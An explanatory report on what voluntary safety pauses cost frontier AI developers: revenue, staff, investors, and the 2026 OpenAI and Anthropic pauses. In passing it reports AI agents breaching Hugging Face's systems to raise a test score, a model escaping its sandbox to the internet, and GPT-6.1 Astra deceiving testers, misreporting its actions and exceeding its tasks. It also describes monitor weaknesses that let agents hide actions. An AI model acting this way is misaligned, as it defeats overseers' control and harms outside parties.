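# Keeping staff, revenue and investors during a voluntary frontier AI pause

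## What does a company stop when it pauses, and who bears the cost?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In a voluntary pause, such a company chooses, without being legally ordered to, to temporarily stop some or all training, internal use or release of its most capable models. The usual reason is safety, because the company does not trust a model's behaviour or its own ability to test and contain it. Campaigners suggested the idea as early as 2023. It became a practical matter for managers in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the breach forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI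 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The prisoner's dilemma in that title comes from game theory. All the developers might be better off if everybody slowed down, but a company that slows down alone risks losing its customers to the others. A joint pause by several competing developers would remove much of that disadvantage. For a company that pauses alone, the size of the disadvantage depends on how it makes money and exactly what it stops.

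### How a frontier developer earns its money

Individual users can pay a fixed monthly subscription for a chatbot or coding assistant. Businesses mostly pay by usage. Their software sends requests to the model, and the developer bills them per token, a small unit of text, code or image that the model reads or writes. Some revenue also comes through the big cloud companies, which rent out computing power and resell the models to their clients. Metered use brings in most of the revenue at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. The company has told investors that it expects this to continue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

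Metered income is a problem for a company considering a pause, because customers can leave without cancelling anything. They can send some or all of their requests to another developer's model. Rolfes, an analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, called the revenue repeatable "but not necessarily contractual". Anthropic has warned that many of its large clients have no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

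A developer's largest expense is computing, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that both train its models and run them for customers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that a developer has to book much of this capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use. Under these contracts, called computing commitments, the developer often owes the money whether or not it uses the chips. When Anthropic filed its S-1, the document that a company must publish before selling shares to the American public, Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company is bound to its suppliers even though its customers can leave.

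A developer also can't rely on one good model for years of revenue. Anthropic told investors that new releases drive usage and revenue, and that staying competitive takes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. This means the next model is already in training while the last one is still new. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives two reasons for this pace: no leading company has stayed ahead for long, and prices keep falling. OpenAI cut its prices in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models in September. A model without a successor therefore loses value even if it works as well as before.

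A company's lead is usually measured as the time its nearest rival would need to match its best model. Leads in this industry are short. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that even open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by only about four months, as Yeni Şafak reports. If its rivals keep up their speed, a company that stops all progress for two months loses two months of lead, and it restarts from behind if its lead was shorter than that.

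### Five things a company can stop

The mildest option is to stop a single large training run. Existing products stay on sale, so current revenue continues. The company can move the researchers and chips to other projects, or use the chips to serve paying customers if it is short of capacity. Anthropic has done something similar. It disclosed in a filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, The Indian Express reported. Stopping a run leaves a gap in the release schedule months later. The length of the gap depends on whether the run was an experiment or the company's next flagship.

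A company can go further and stop all reinforcement learning (RL) training, in which a model attempts tasks, such as repairing a piece of software, and the developer's system adjusts it according to how well it does. RL normally follows a very large stage of training in which the model learns to predict text. Developers put nearly every model they mean to sell through RL, so stopping it delays nearly all their upcoming models rather than just one. The company still earns income from models already on the market and can release a model that has finished training. Testing and much safety research can also continue, but some safety research stops because developers also use RL to teach models to behave well. Safety research competes with model development for computing, money and skilled researchers, as Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus, so a training pause frees some of each for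 safety work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety when it paused frontier training in August 2026.

Stopping the internal use of a model doesn't reduce sales on the first day. Developers use their newest models to write code and run experiments, often well before any customer sees them, and a company that forbids this at first loses only that help. But the help has become valuable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a plan built around this process and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. If that is right, an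 internal ban that seems to cost almost nothing in the first quarter could be among the most expensive choices over a year, because it would delay every later model.

A release hold keeps a finished model off the market while research and existing products continue. Almost no technical work has to stop, and the company still earns money from its older models, but it forgoes income from a new model whose training it has already paid for. It keeps its technical lead, because its researchers can still build on the better model, but its commercial lead shrinks because customers compare only the products they can buy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, though he is describing the company he runs. A release hold also does little about dangers that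 arise before release. Heath reported that OpenAI's August pause followed an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, an isolated test environment.

Finally, a company can stop selling models that are already on the market. This is the only kind of pause that cuts off existing income, and metered income stops the same day. Research and training can continue in full, at least until money runs short. Customers who have built products on the model must find a substitute immediately, and some will not come back. The company can limit the disruption by withdrawing only its newest model and keeping older ones on sale, or by disabling a dangerous capability for most users. Even so, this is more like a product recall than a research pause, and a company would need a much stronger reason to do it.

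A company can combine these measures, and a serious safety problem may force it to. For example, stopping both RL training and internal use does not affect current sales but nearly halts most work on better models.

In the autumn of 2026, several executives endorsed pacing, which is looser than a pause. In his September essay Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, and he tied most of the plan to coordination between companies and governments. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while arguing for a slower pace. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the research group AI Futures Project, defines pacing a little differently, as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability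 level are developed. Under either definition, a developer could keep using its chips throughout. Pacing might still lead it to postpone a training run or hold back a release, so pacing and pausing overlap in practice, but executives who endorse pacing have not thereby agreed to accept the costs of a pause.

### Who can make a pause expensive

Five groups supply something that a paused company needs, and each can take it away.

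- Customers can withdraw their spending.
- Computing suppliers can withhold further capacity, and lenders can refuse new credit or demand early repayment if the company breaks the terms of a loan.
- Investors can withhold the next round of money or sell the shares they already own.
- Employees with shares can withdraw their labour and take their skills to a rival.
- Directors can withdraw their approval of the pause, or of the chief executive who ordered it.

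Technology companies pay researchers partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees come to own them over time by staying. If a grant vests in equal yearly parts over four years, someone who resigns after the first year keeps a quarter of the shares and forfeits the rest. Unvested shares therefore give employees a reason to stay during a pause, but only while they expect the shares to be worth something, and a rival can offer to make up the loss. A company that refuses to pause may also lose staff, because not all of them want to go faster. According to the AI Futures Project, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support the tools needed for deliberate pacing.

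Unlike the other groups, directors must weigh the interests that the law specifies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1* (2026). This lets them accept a loss for the sake of safety, but it doesn't specify how large a loss.

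Some parties belong to several groups. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. During an Anthropic pause, they would still be paid under their computing contracts. Their shares in the company might fall in value, and they would have less to resell, but their own models might attract some of the customers leaving Anthropic. It is hard to predict which of these interests would govern their behaviour.

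Who bears the cost also depends on what else the company owns. Google and Meta could still cover their expenses with advertising revenue if they stopped work on AI models for a while, and their shareholders would hardly notice a short pause. Anthropic gets substantially all of its revenue from AI, as Yeni Şafak reports, so its shareholders, including employees who own shares, would bear the whole cost. Suppliers with non-cancelable contracts are the best protected, as long as the company can pay.

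### Steady costs and sudden ones

Some costs of a pause grow with every week it lasts. The company keeps paying for computing and salaries while its lead shrinks, customers gradually move to newer models, and the price it can charge for its old models keeps falling. A finance department can roughly estimate these costs beforehand and work out how many weeks the company can afford.

Part of the steady cost is easy to overlook because of how fast-growing companies report their income. They often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $10 million last month has a run rate of $120 million, even if it took in only $60 million over the past twelve months. The run rate is a projection, and investors who rely on it usually expect it to keep rising. During a pause, it may stop rising. The company then earns as much each month as before but is worth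 less, because its shareholders had paid for growth.

Other losses happen all at once or not at all. A funding round may fail, a research team may resign together, a lender may declare a default, or the board may dismiss the chief executive. These are much harder to budget for because they depend on what people expect one another to do. An investor who thinks other investors will stay away has good reason to stay away too, and a researcher may leave mainly because her colleagues are leaving. A sudden loss can therefore come on the day the company announces a pause, before the steady costs have added up to much.

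Investors can change their view of a company quickly. In October 2026, some current and prospective investors valued Anthropic at markedly less than they had a week earlier, after the company disclosed some financial details at an investor event, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. (Yeni Şafak dates the higher valuation to mid-August, which would make the fall less abrupt.) The fall followed ordinary business news, not a pause. A private company is less exposed to such changes than a listed one, because it needs its investors' approval only when it raises money, while the stock market reprices a listed company every trading day. Altman gave safety as his reason for keeping OpenAI off the market in 2026, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" in an interview that The Indian Express quoted.

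According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned in its filing that growth below expectations could strain its cash and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements, because its revenue depends on use while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. A slow loss of customers during a pause would do no dramatic harm for months, then serious harm when a payment or loan test came due. A company that ended its pause could start to win back customers with its next release, but it could not undo a default, and the researchers who left might by then have shares vesting elsewhere.

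## What happened to companies that paused?

No pause in 2026 lasted long enough for a company to run out of cash. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work for days or weeks, and both kept selling their existing models. Evidence on longer pauses comes from other industries, mainly self-driving cars, where whole fleets stayed off the road for months after accidents.

| Measure | What stopped | What continued | Dates | Stated reason | Condition for resuming |
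|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer RL pause | RL training on its latest models intended for release | Sales, and some research under new controls | Two weeks, after the July breach; announced 18 August | Time to secure research systems and widen monitoring | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | One frontier run | Smaller training runs and tests | On hold until 28 August | Too little evidence that models would behave as intended | New safety and security requirements in force |
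| OpenAI's September pause | Training, evaluation and internal tool use for its most capable models | Sales | 20 September to 1 October | A model in training had reached the internet | Confidence in "additional safeguards" |
| OpenAI's hold on GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Sales of older models; launch of the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol | From 28 September, with no end date | Deceptive behaviour and overstepping of authority in tests | Meeting OpenAI's standard for release |
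| Anthropic's RL halt | RL in higher-risk training environments | Sales and other training | Several weeks; disclosed 31 August | Unauthorised actions by Claude | Real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes |

### OpenAI's summer pauses

Right after the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The two-week pause in RL training was a separate step that applied to the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI described that pause in the past tense when it announced it on 18 August.

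On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy for handling dangerous capabilities. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, and a White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

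OpenAI has not been entirely consistent about why it paused. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the breach had made the work more urgent (Fortune, 2026). It later described the RL pause as a response to the breach. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already committed it to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold, according to Fortune. So OpenAI was at least partly keeping an earlier promise, which is easier to defend to investors than a decision made on the spot.

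Fortune called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety. OpenAI had taken a smaller step in July, when it suspended internal access to one model. It restored part of that access after building a new monitoring system, which caught considerably more of the model's misbehaviour when OpenAI replayed earlier cases.

Some of OpenAI's work stopped for longer than the headline figure of two weeks. The largest planned RL run stayed on hold because OpenAI wanted to train and test at a smaller scale first, to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the model would behave as intended. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In mid-August, many other research jobs were also waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved its safety research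 first.

### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, the new safeguards failed to stop a research model in training from using a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* and IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) date this incident to 20 September. A syndicated report, NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, gives 2 September, which is almost certainly a typing error. ANI quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed "11 days" after the pause began, and counting back from the resumption on 1 October gives 20 September.

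A smaller discrepancy concerns when the pause began. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, wrote that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents on Friday 25 September. A pause that began that day would have lasted only six days, so OpenAI evidently counts from the incident rather than from its announcement.

This pause was broader than the summer one because it also covered evaluations and internal work in which the models used tools. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops. To test whether it was ready, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and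 barred internet access for frontier training before resuming (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

OpenAI both set this condition and judged whether it had met it. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in its internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

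OpenAI's August rules called for an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and otherwise had to stop the job. In the September incident, the alert came after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took roughly another two and a half hours to stop the training run, according to Mint. If this alert counted as one of the most serious, the response was about two hours over that limit.

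A second pause so soon after the first is worse for a company's finances than one would expect from its length of 11 days. Managers can plan around one interruption, but they can't promise customers or investors a date for the next model if pauses recur every month or two.

### The shelved flagship

On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes failed to describe accurately what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.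 Astra was not the model behind the September incident.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problem as a trade-off. Models can be "lazy", giving up when a task gets hard, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on this. But a model that persists is also more likely to carry on when it should stop and ask. OpenAI was selling the model on its ability to finish long tasks with little human help, so the safety problem was closely tied to the feature customers would have paid for. It would be hard to fix the problem quickly without weakening that feature.

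The timing was also awkward because OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products, was the next day. Days later the company launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model. A developer with several models in preparation can partly fill the gap left by a release hold, though it has to sell much more of a cheaper model to earn the same revenue.

### Anthropic's partial halt

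In mid-August Anthropic's position was that it did not need to pause because its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require it to, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August it disclosed that it had halted RL training for several weeks in its higher-risk environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. It had also stopped some outside cybersecurity evaluations. Claude had taken unauthorised actions during testing, and Anthropic said it needed time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

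Anthropic had no public commitment to do this. It had once promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but had withdrawn that promise in February.

Anthropic also reassigned about 150 product engineers. This may have set it back more than the idle training environments did, because a company can usually find another use for chips within hours, while a product team that leaves for a month delays its project by about that long. If all 150 were away for four weeks, Anthropic gave up 600 engineer-weeks of product work, or about 12 years of one engineer's time. That loss is noticeable but small for a company of its size, and customers would see only that some features arrived somewhat late.

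### What did these pauses visibly cost?

OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It quantified only the computing power for its new monitoring system, which it put at roughly 20% of the computing it uses to run the models being monitored. Work that needed 100 chips now needs about 120, so if the company has no spare chips, it can do only about 83% as much of this work. In *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, Deutscher (2026) suggested that the expense could lead OpenAI to raise prices in the long term. Because the expense comes from the safeguards, it continues after the pause has ended.

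The delay to Astra is harder to measure because OpenAI had not announced a release date. The model came out on 3 September, less than four weeks after the company paused work on it and at most about two months after the July breach, so any time OpenAI lost was less than that.

OpenAI's research as a whole seems to have carried on at full speed. The number of experiments per researcher reached its highest recorded level in mid-August, around the time of the RL pause, according to Fortune (2026). The typical researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. These figures suggest that researchers had plenty to do, but the pause may still have slowed progress. Researchers turn to small experiments when the big runs are on hold, and a count of experiments gives a trivial one the same weight as an important one.

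OpenAI's revenue appeared to rise sharply. The Business Times reported in mid-August that the company's run rate had passed $40 billion. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. Taken at face value, these figures mean monthly revenue rose from about $3.3 billion to about $5.8 billion in under seven weeks. The second figure is uncertain, and the two may not count exactly the same things, but they show no sign that customers left.

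OpenAI's experience does not show that pausing is harmless. The company never took a product off the market, so its customers had no reason to leave.

OpenAI's sales in September also owed a lot to work it had finished before the summer's trouble. GPT-6 Astra, which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called a "generational leap", went on sale between the two revenue reports. It came from OpenAI's largest training run up to then, which used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A company that pauses just after training a strong model can keep selling it for a while, so its results would look much better than if it paused at the end of a model's commercial life.

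The effects of a training pause come later. The large run that OpenAI held until 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so any lost revenue would fall in the months when those versions would have been on sale. GPT-6.1 Astra likewise could not have earned anything before October. Nobody outside the company knows how fast revenue would have grown without the pauses. Even with a rise from $40 billion to $70 billion, OpenAI could have lost several billion that would not appear in any accounts.

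### What rivals did, and the case for cynicism

OpenAI's competitors did not wait for it to release GPT-6 Astra. When the model finally came out, Anthropic was already selling Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta had just released Muse Spark 1.3. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted that both scored higher than Astra on the Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Astra scored 61, no more than OpenAI's previous model and five points below Fable.

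That ranking can't show what effect the pause's two weeks of lost RL training had, because a change in the scoring method was enough to erase the gap. Artificial Analysis revised its index a few days later, and Astra and Fable tied for first place in the new version. Anthropic had also been holding back some of its own training that summer, so OpenAI was not competing against a rival that was training at full speed.

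Sceptics argue that the companies sacrificed little. Axios noted in August that both were slowing some releases or pausing some work, "but neither is stopping". Fortune (2026) noted that the pauses came while both were reportedly preparing to list their shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that they now seemed to be competing to look more attuned to safety. On this view, a short pause is advertising that reassures regulators and nervous corporate customers while costing the company few of that month's sales.

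This view has some merit, because the pauses were brief and OpenAI told the public about the first one only when it was mostly over. It launched Astra two days after a long post about the model's dangers, and Brockman ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

But publicity doesn't explain everything the companies did. In its own tests in September, OpenAI found real ways out of its research systems, which it would have wanted to close regardless of publicity. Shelving a flagship model the day before a developer conference is bad marketing, especially when the stated reason is that the model deceives its users. And OpenAI has since postponed its listing, which weakens the idea that it paused to please new shareholders.

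The sceptics are more convincing when they argue that these pauses are weak evidence about future ones. If good publicity made up for some of what the companies lost, the next company to pause may not get the same benefit, and a company that pauses for the third or fourth time may start to look unreliable instead of careful. A company considering a six-month pause can also learn very little from an 11-day one.

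### Cruise: a pause that never really ended

Self-driving car companies are more like frontier AI developers than companies in most industries are. They spend billions on software before they earn much, they compete for the same engineers, and a failure can hurt people who never agreed to take part.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco and several other American cities. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise chose to stop its driverless service everywhere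 else in the country.

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive and co-founder, resigned on 19 November. In December Cruise dismissed nine executives and then laid off about 900 people, roughly a quarter of its staff. GM had lost about $2.7 billion on Cruise that year and planned to cut its spending on the company by about $1 billion in 2024. Cruise returned some cars to the road in the spring with human drivers, but it never reopened its driverless taxi service. In December 2024, nearly 14 months after the suspension, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion since 2016. About half of the remaining employees lost their jobs two months later.

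The voluntary pause caused little of this damage. Cruise could not have carried passengers without a driver in California, its most important market, even if it had kept operating elsewhere. Its dealings with officials made things worse. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise later admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

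The long stop gave a rival time to get ahead. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, kept operating, and by late October 2024 it was providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week. When GM gave up on robotaxis, it cited an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand the business. Both problems had got worse while Cruise's cars were parked. Cruise had very little revenue to lose, but the pause still hurt it because GM was paying for a large workforce that was no longer getting closer to building a business.

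Cruise's case is worrying for an AI developer because it shows that a parent company can lose patience before it runs out of money. GM could afford to keep funding Cruise and did so for more than a year after the accident, but it stopped when the potential payoff no longer seemed worth the wait.

### Uber: nine months off the road

Uber's self-driving unit survived a stop of about nine months. On 18 March 2018, one of its test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber suspended all testing on public roads. Arizona's governor withdrew Uber's permission to test there eight days after the crash, so, as with Cruise, the voluntary stop overlapped with a compulsory one.

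In May 2018 Uber closed its Arizona operation and laid off about 300 people, most of them test drivers. It cut about 100 more drivers in Pittsburgh and San Francisco in July. Most of the engineers kept their jobs, since they could still develop the software on private tracks and in simulation. Uber spent $457 million that year on research and development for self-driving cars and its other experimental technologies. The cars returned to public roads in Pittsburgh in December, with two employees in each car and a low speed limit.

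The unit could also still raise money after a fatal accident and a pause of most of a year. In April 2019, 13 months after the accident, Toyota, the car-parts maker Denso and a SoftBank fund agreed to invest $1 billion in it at a valuation of $7.25 billion.

The recovery did not last. In December 2020 Uber handed the unit to Aurora, a competitor, in a deal that press reports valued at about $4 billion, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of it. The pandemic had cut deeply into Uber's taxi business, and the company was under pressure to stop losing money. The nine lost months can't have helped, but it would be wrong to blame the sale on them. The accident also had other causes. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber's safety procedures were inadequate.

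### Tylenol: a full recovery

The best-known case of a company that stopped selling a product and recovered is Johnson & Johnson, which withdrew Tylenol, its leading painkiller, in 1982. That autumn, someone put cyanide into Tylenol capsules in shops around Chicago and killed seven people. Johnson & Johnson stopped advertising the drug and recalled about 31 million bottles nationwide, at a cost of about $100 million.

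Tylenol's share of the American painkiller market fell from 37% to 7%, according to a 2002 retrospective by Judith Rehak in the International Herald Tribune. Johnson & Johnson had the capsules back on sale within about two months, in new tamper-evident packaging. A year later, Tylenol's share had recovered to 30%.

Executives like this story because it suggests that customers reward a company for putting safety first. It is probably good evidence that a fast, candid withdrawal can save a brand. The poisonings, not the recall, drove customers away, and many returned once they had a visible reason to think the product was safe.

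The Tylenol recall differs from an AI pause in other ways. A criminal had tampered with the capsules, so Johnson & Johnson needed better packaging, which it could design in weeks. It did not have to work out what was wrong with its own product. Tylenol also brought in less than a tenth of the company's sales, so the rest of the business could pay for the recall. Federal regulators soon required tamper-resistant packaging for similar medicines, so competitors had to pay for it too.

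Above all, the drug did not become obsolete while it was off the shelves, because no rival produced a much better painkiller in that time. AI models become outdated far faster, so a developer that withdrew its best model for two months could lose customers who still trusted the developer.

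## How much revenue does a pause cost?

Frontier developers earn most of their revenue from their newest models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. This figure shows which models customers use now, not what they would do if no newer model came out, so it doesn't imply that a six-month pause would cost the company 80% of its sales.

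### Why most revenue comes from recent models

Suppose a developer releases a better model every three months, and its customers switch to each one within weeks. Nearly all its revenue then comes from models under six months old, even if it never wins a new customer. If it releases nothing for six months, the share of revenue from such models falls to zero by definition, even if every customer keeps paying.

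Customers often move to the newest version even when the old one is good enough. Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Anthropic's prospectus (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Anthropic also switches off its older models, which forces the remaining users to move. Without Opus 5.5, many of these customers would probably have kept paying for Opus 5, unless a rival had offered something better or cheaper.

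A more efficient model can reduce revenue for a while. If customers pay 40% less per task, they have to run about 67% more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same amount. Holding back such a model may therefore cost little in the first weeks, although customers can look for savings elsewhere.

The 80% figure is more relevant if a company withdraws models that are already on sale. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If recent models accounted for 80% of that, they brought in about $147 million a day. If half of this spending moved to Anthropic's older models and the other half to competitors, withdrawing all the recent models would cost Anthropic about $74 million a day.

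### Anthropic's slow summer

Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea of what happens to revenue when customers like a developer's models less. Revenue grew by 47%, down from 144% in the previous quarter, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. (These figures come from an amended prospectus and replace the 45% growth and $16.8 billion of revenue that the company had earlier given investors.) The blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown largely to the models. He writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that Fable had problems with data retention, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

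The table shows Anthropic's quarterly revenue since the start of 2025. The figures come from the company's filings, as reported in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Financial Express and The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Revenue for three of the quarters is the difference between published totals.

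| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.38 billion | |
| April to June 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% |
| July to September 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% |
| October to December 2025 | $2.05 billion | 48% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 131% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

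In dollars, Anthropic's growth slowed by about a fifth, from $6.8 billion of added quarterly revenue in the spring to $5.4 billion in the summer. Its percentage growth rate fell much further because the summer's growth started from a base more than twice as large.

Growth seems to come in bursts rather than follow the seasons. It slowed in the summer of 2025, slowed again that autumn, and then rose sharply in the new year. Some commentators say summer growth may be slow because businesses use less AI then, but two summers are too few to establish a seasonal pattern. Anthropic credits its growth partly to new products such as Claude Code, its coding assistant, and Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work launched in January 2026.

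Anthropic's own price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52%. Anthropic would have needed $11.2 billion more revenue to repeat the spring's 144% growth, and the price cuts account for only about a twentieth of that gap. The $600 million does not include revenue lost from customers who left because a competitor had become cheaper, and OpenAI had cut prices fivefold in July.

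Anthropic also gave up some revenue deliberately. It told investors that 5–7% of its revenue came from distillation, in which other developers train their models on Claude's answers. It said it had cut this back materially in the third quarter, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*. Losing all of it would have cost about $0.6–0.8 billion a quarter at the second quarter's level of sales. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that the amended prospectus gave no further detail on the effect.

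That leaves most of the gap unexplained. Weaker models may explain it, but Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) also raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is approaching saturation. If so, a better model would have helped less than thezvi supposes, and a pause would have cost less.

The timing helps a little in choosing between these explanations. *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”* (赵, 2026) reports an estimate by the blog ZeroHedge that monthly growth fell from about 33% before August to between 3.4% and 6.6% in August and September. The estimate is rough because it relies on an unofficial run rate of $65 billion for the end of July. If it is roughly right, growth had already slowed sharply before Astra went on sale on 3 September, so Astra may have worsened the slowdown but cannot have started it.

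The fourth quarter will be a better test because Anthropic had Opus 5.5 on sale for all of it. Thezvi expects the model to lift sales. The investor Gavin Baker said growth had already picked up in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). But Anthropic left its October run rate blank in the amended prospectus.

Even if the models were the only cause of Anthropic's bad quarter, its sales still rose by billions of dollars in that quarter. This suggests that falling somewhat behind slows a developer's growth well before it shrinks the business. It is weaker evidence about a long pause, because Anthropic kept releasing models throughout the summer.

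### How easily customers can leave

Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending "at any time and for any reason", according to the prospectus as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. Two such customers provided nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest customers together provided about 25% of revenue, and none provided more than 10%.

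The New Republic (2026) still attributes about a fifth of revenue to two customers, widely thought to be SpaceX and Microsoft. That fits the prospectus only if each accounts for almost exactly 10% of revenue, the limit, and the other three share the remaining 5%, so the figure is probably a little high or out of date.

If a customer at the 10% limit left, Anthropic would lose about $1.7 billion a quarter. Some of the biggest customers are the best placed to leave, because they develop AI themselves. Business Standard reports that Meta and Microsoft have expanded their use of in-house tools.

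A pause could hurt growth even if no customers left. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers who together spent $100 a year ago now spend about $900, even after accounting for those who left or cut back. Total revenue in the third quarter was about 12 times its level a year earlier, so most of the increase seems to have come from existing customers using Claude more. If they stopped increasing their use, growth would slow sharply.

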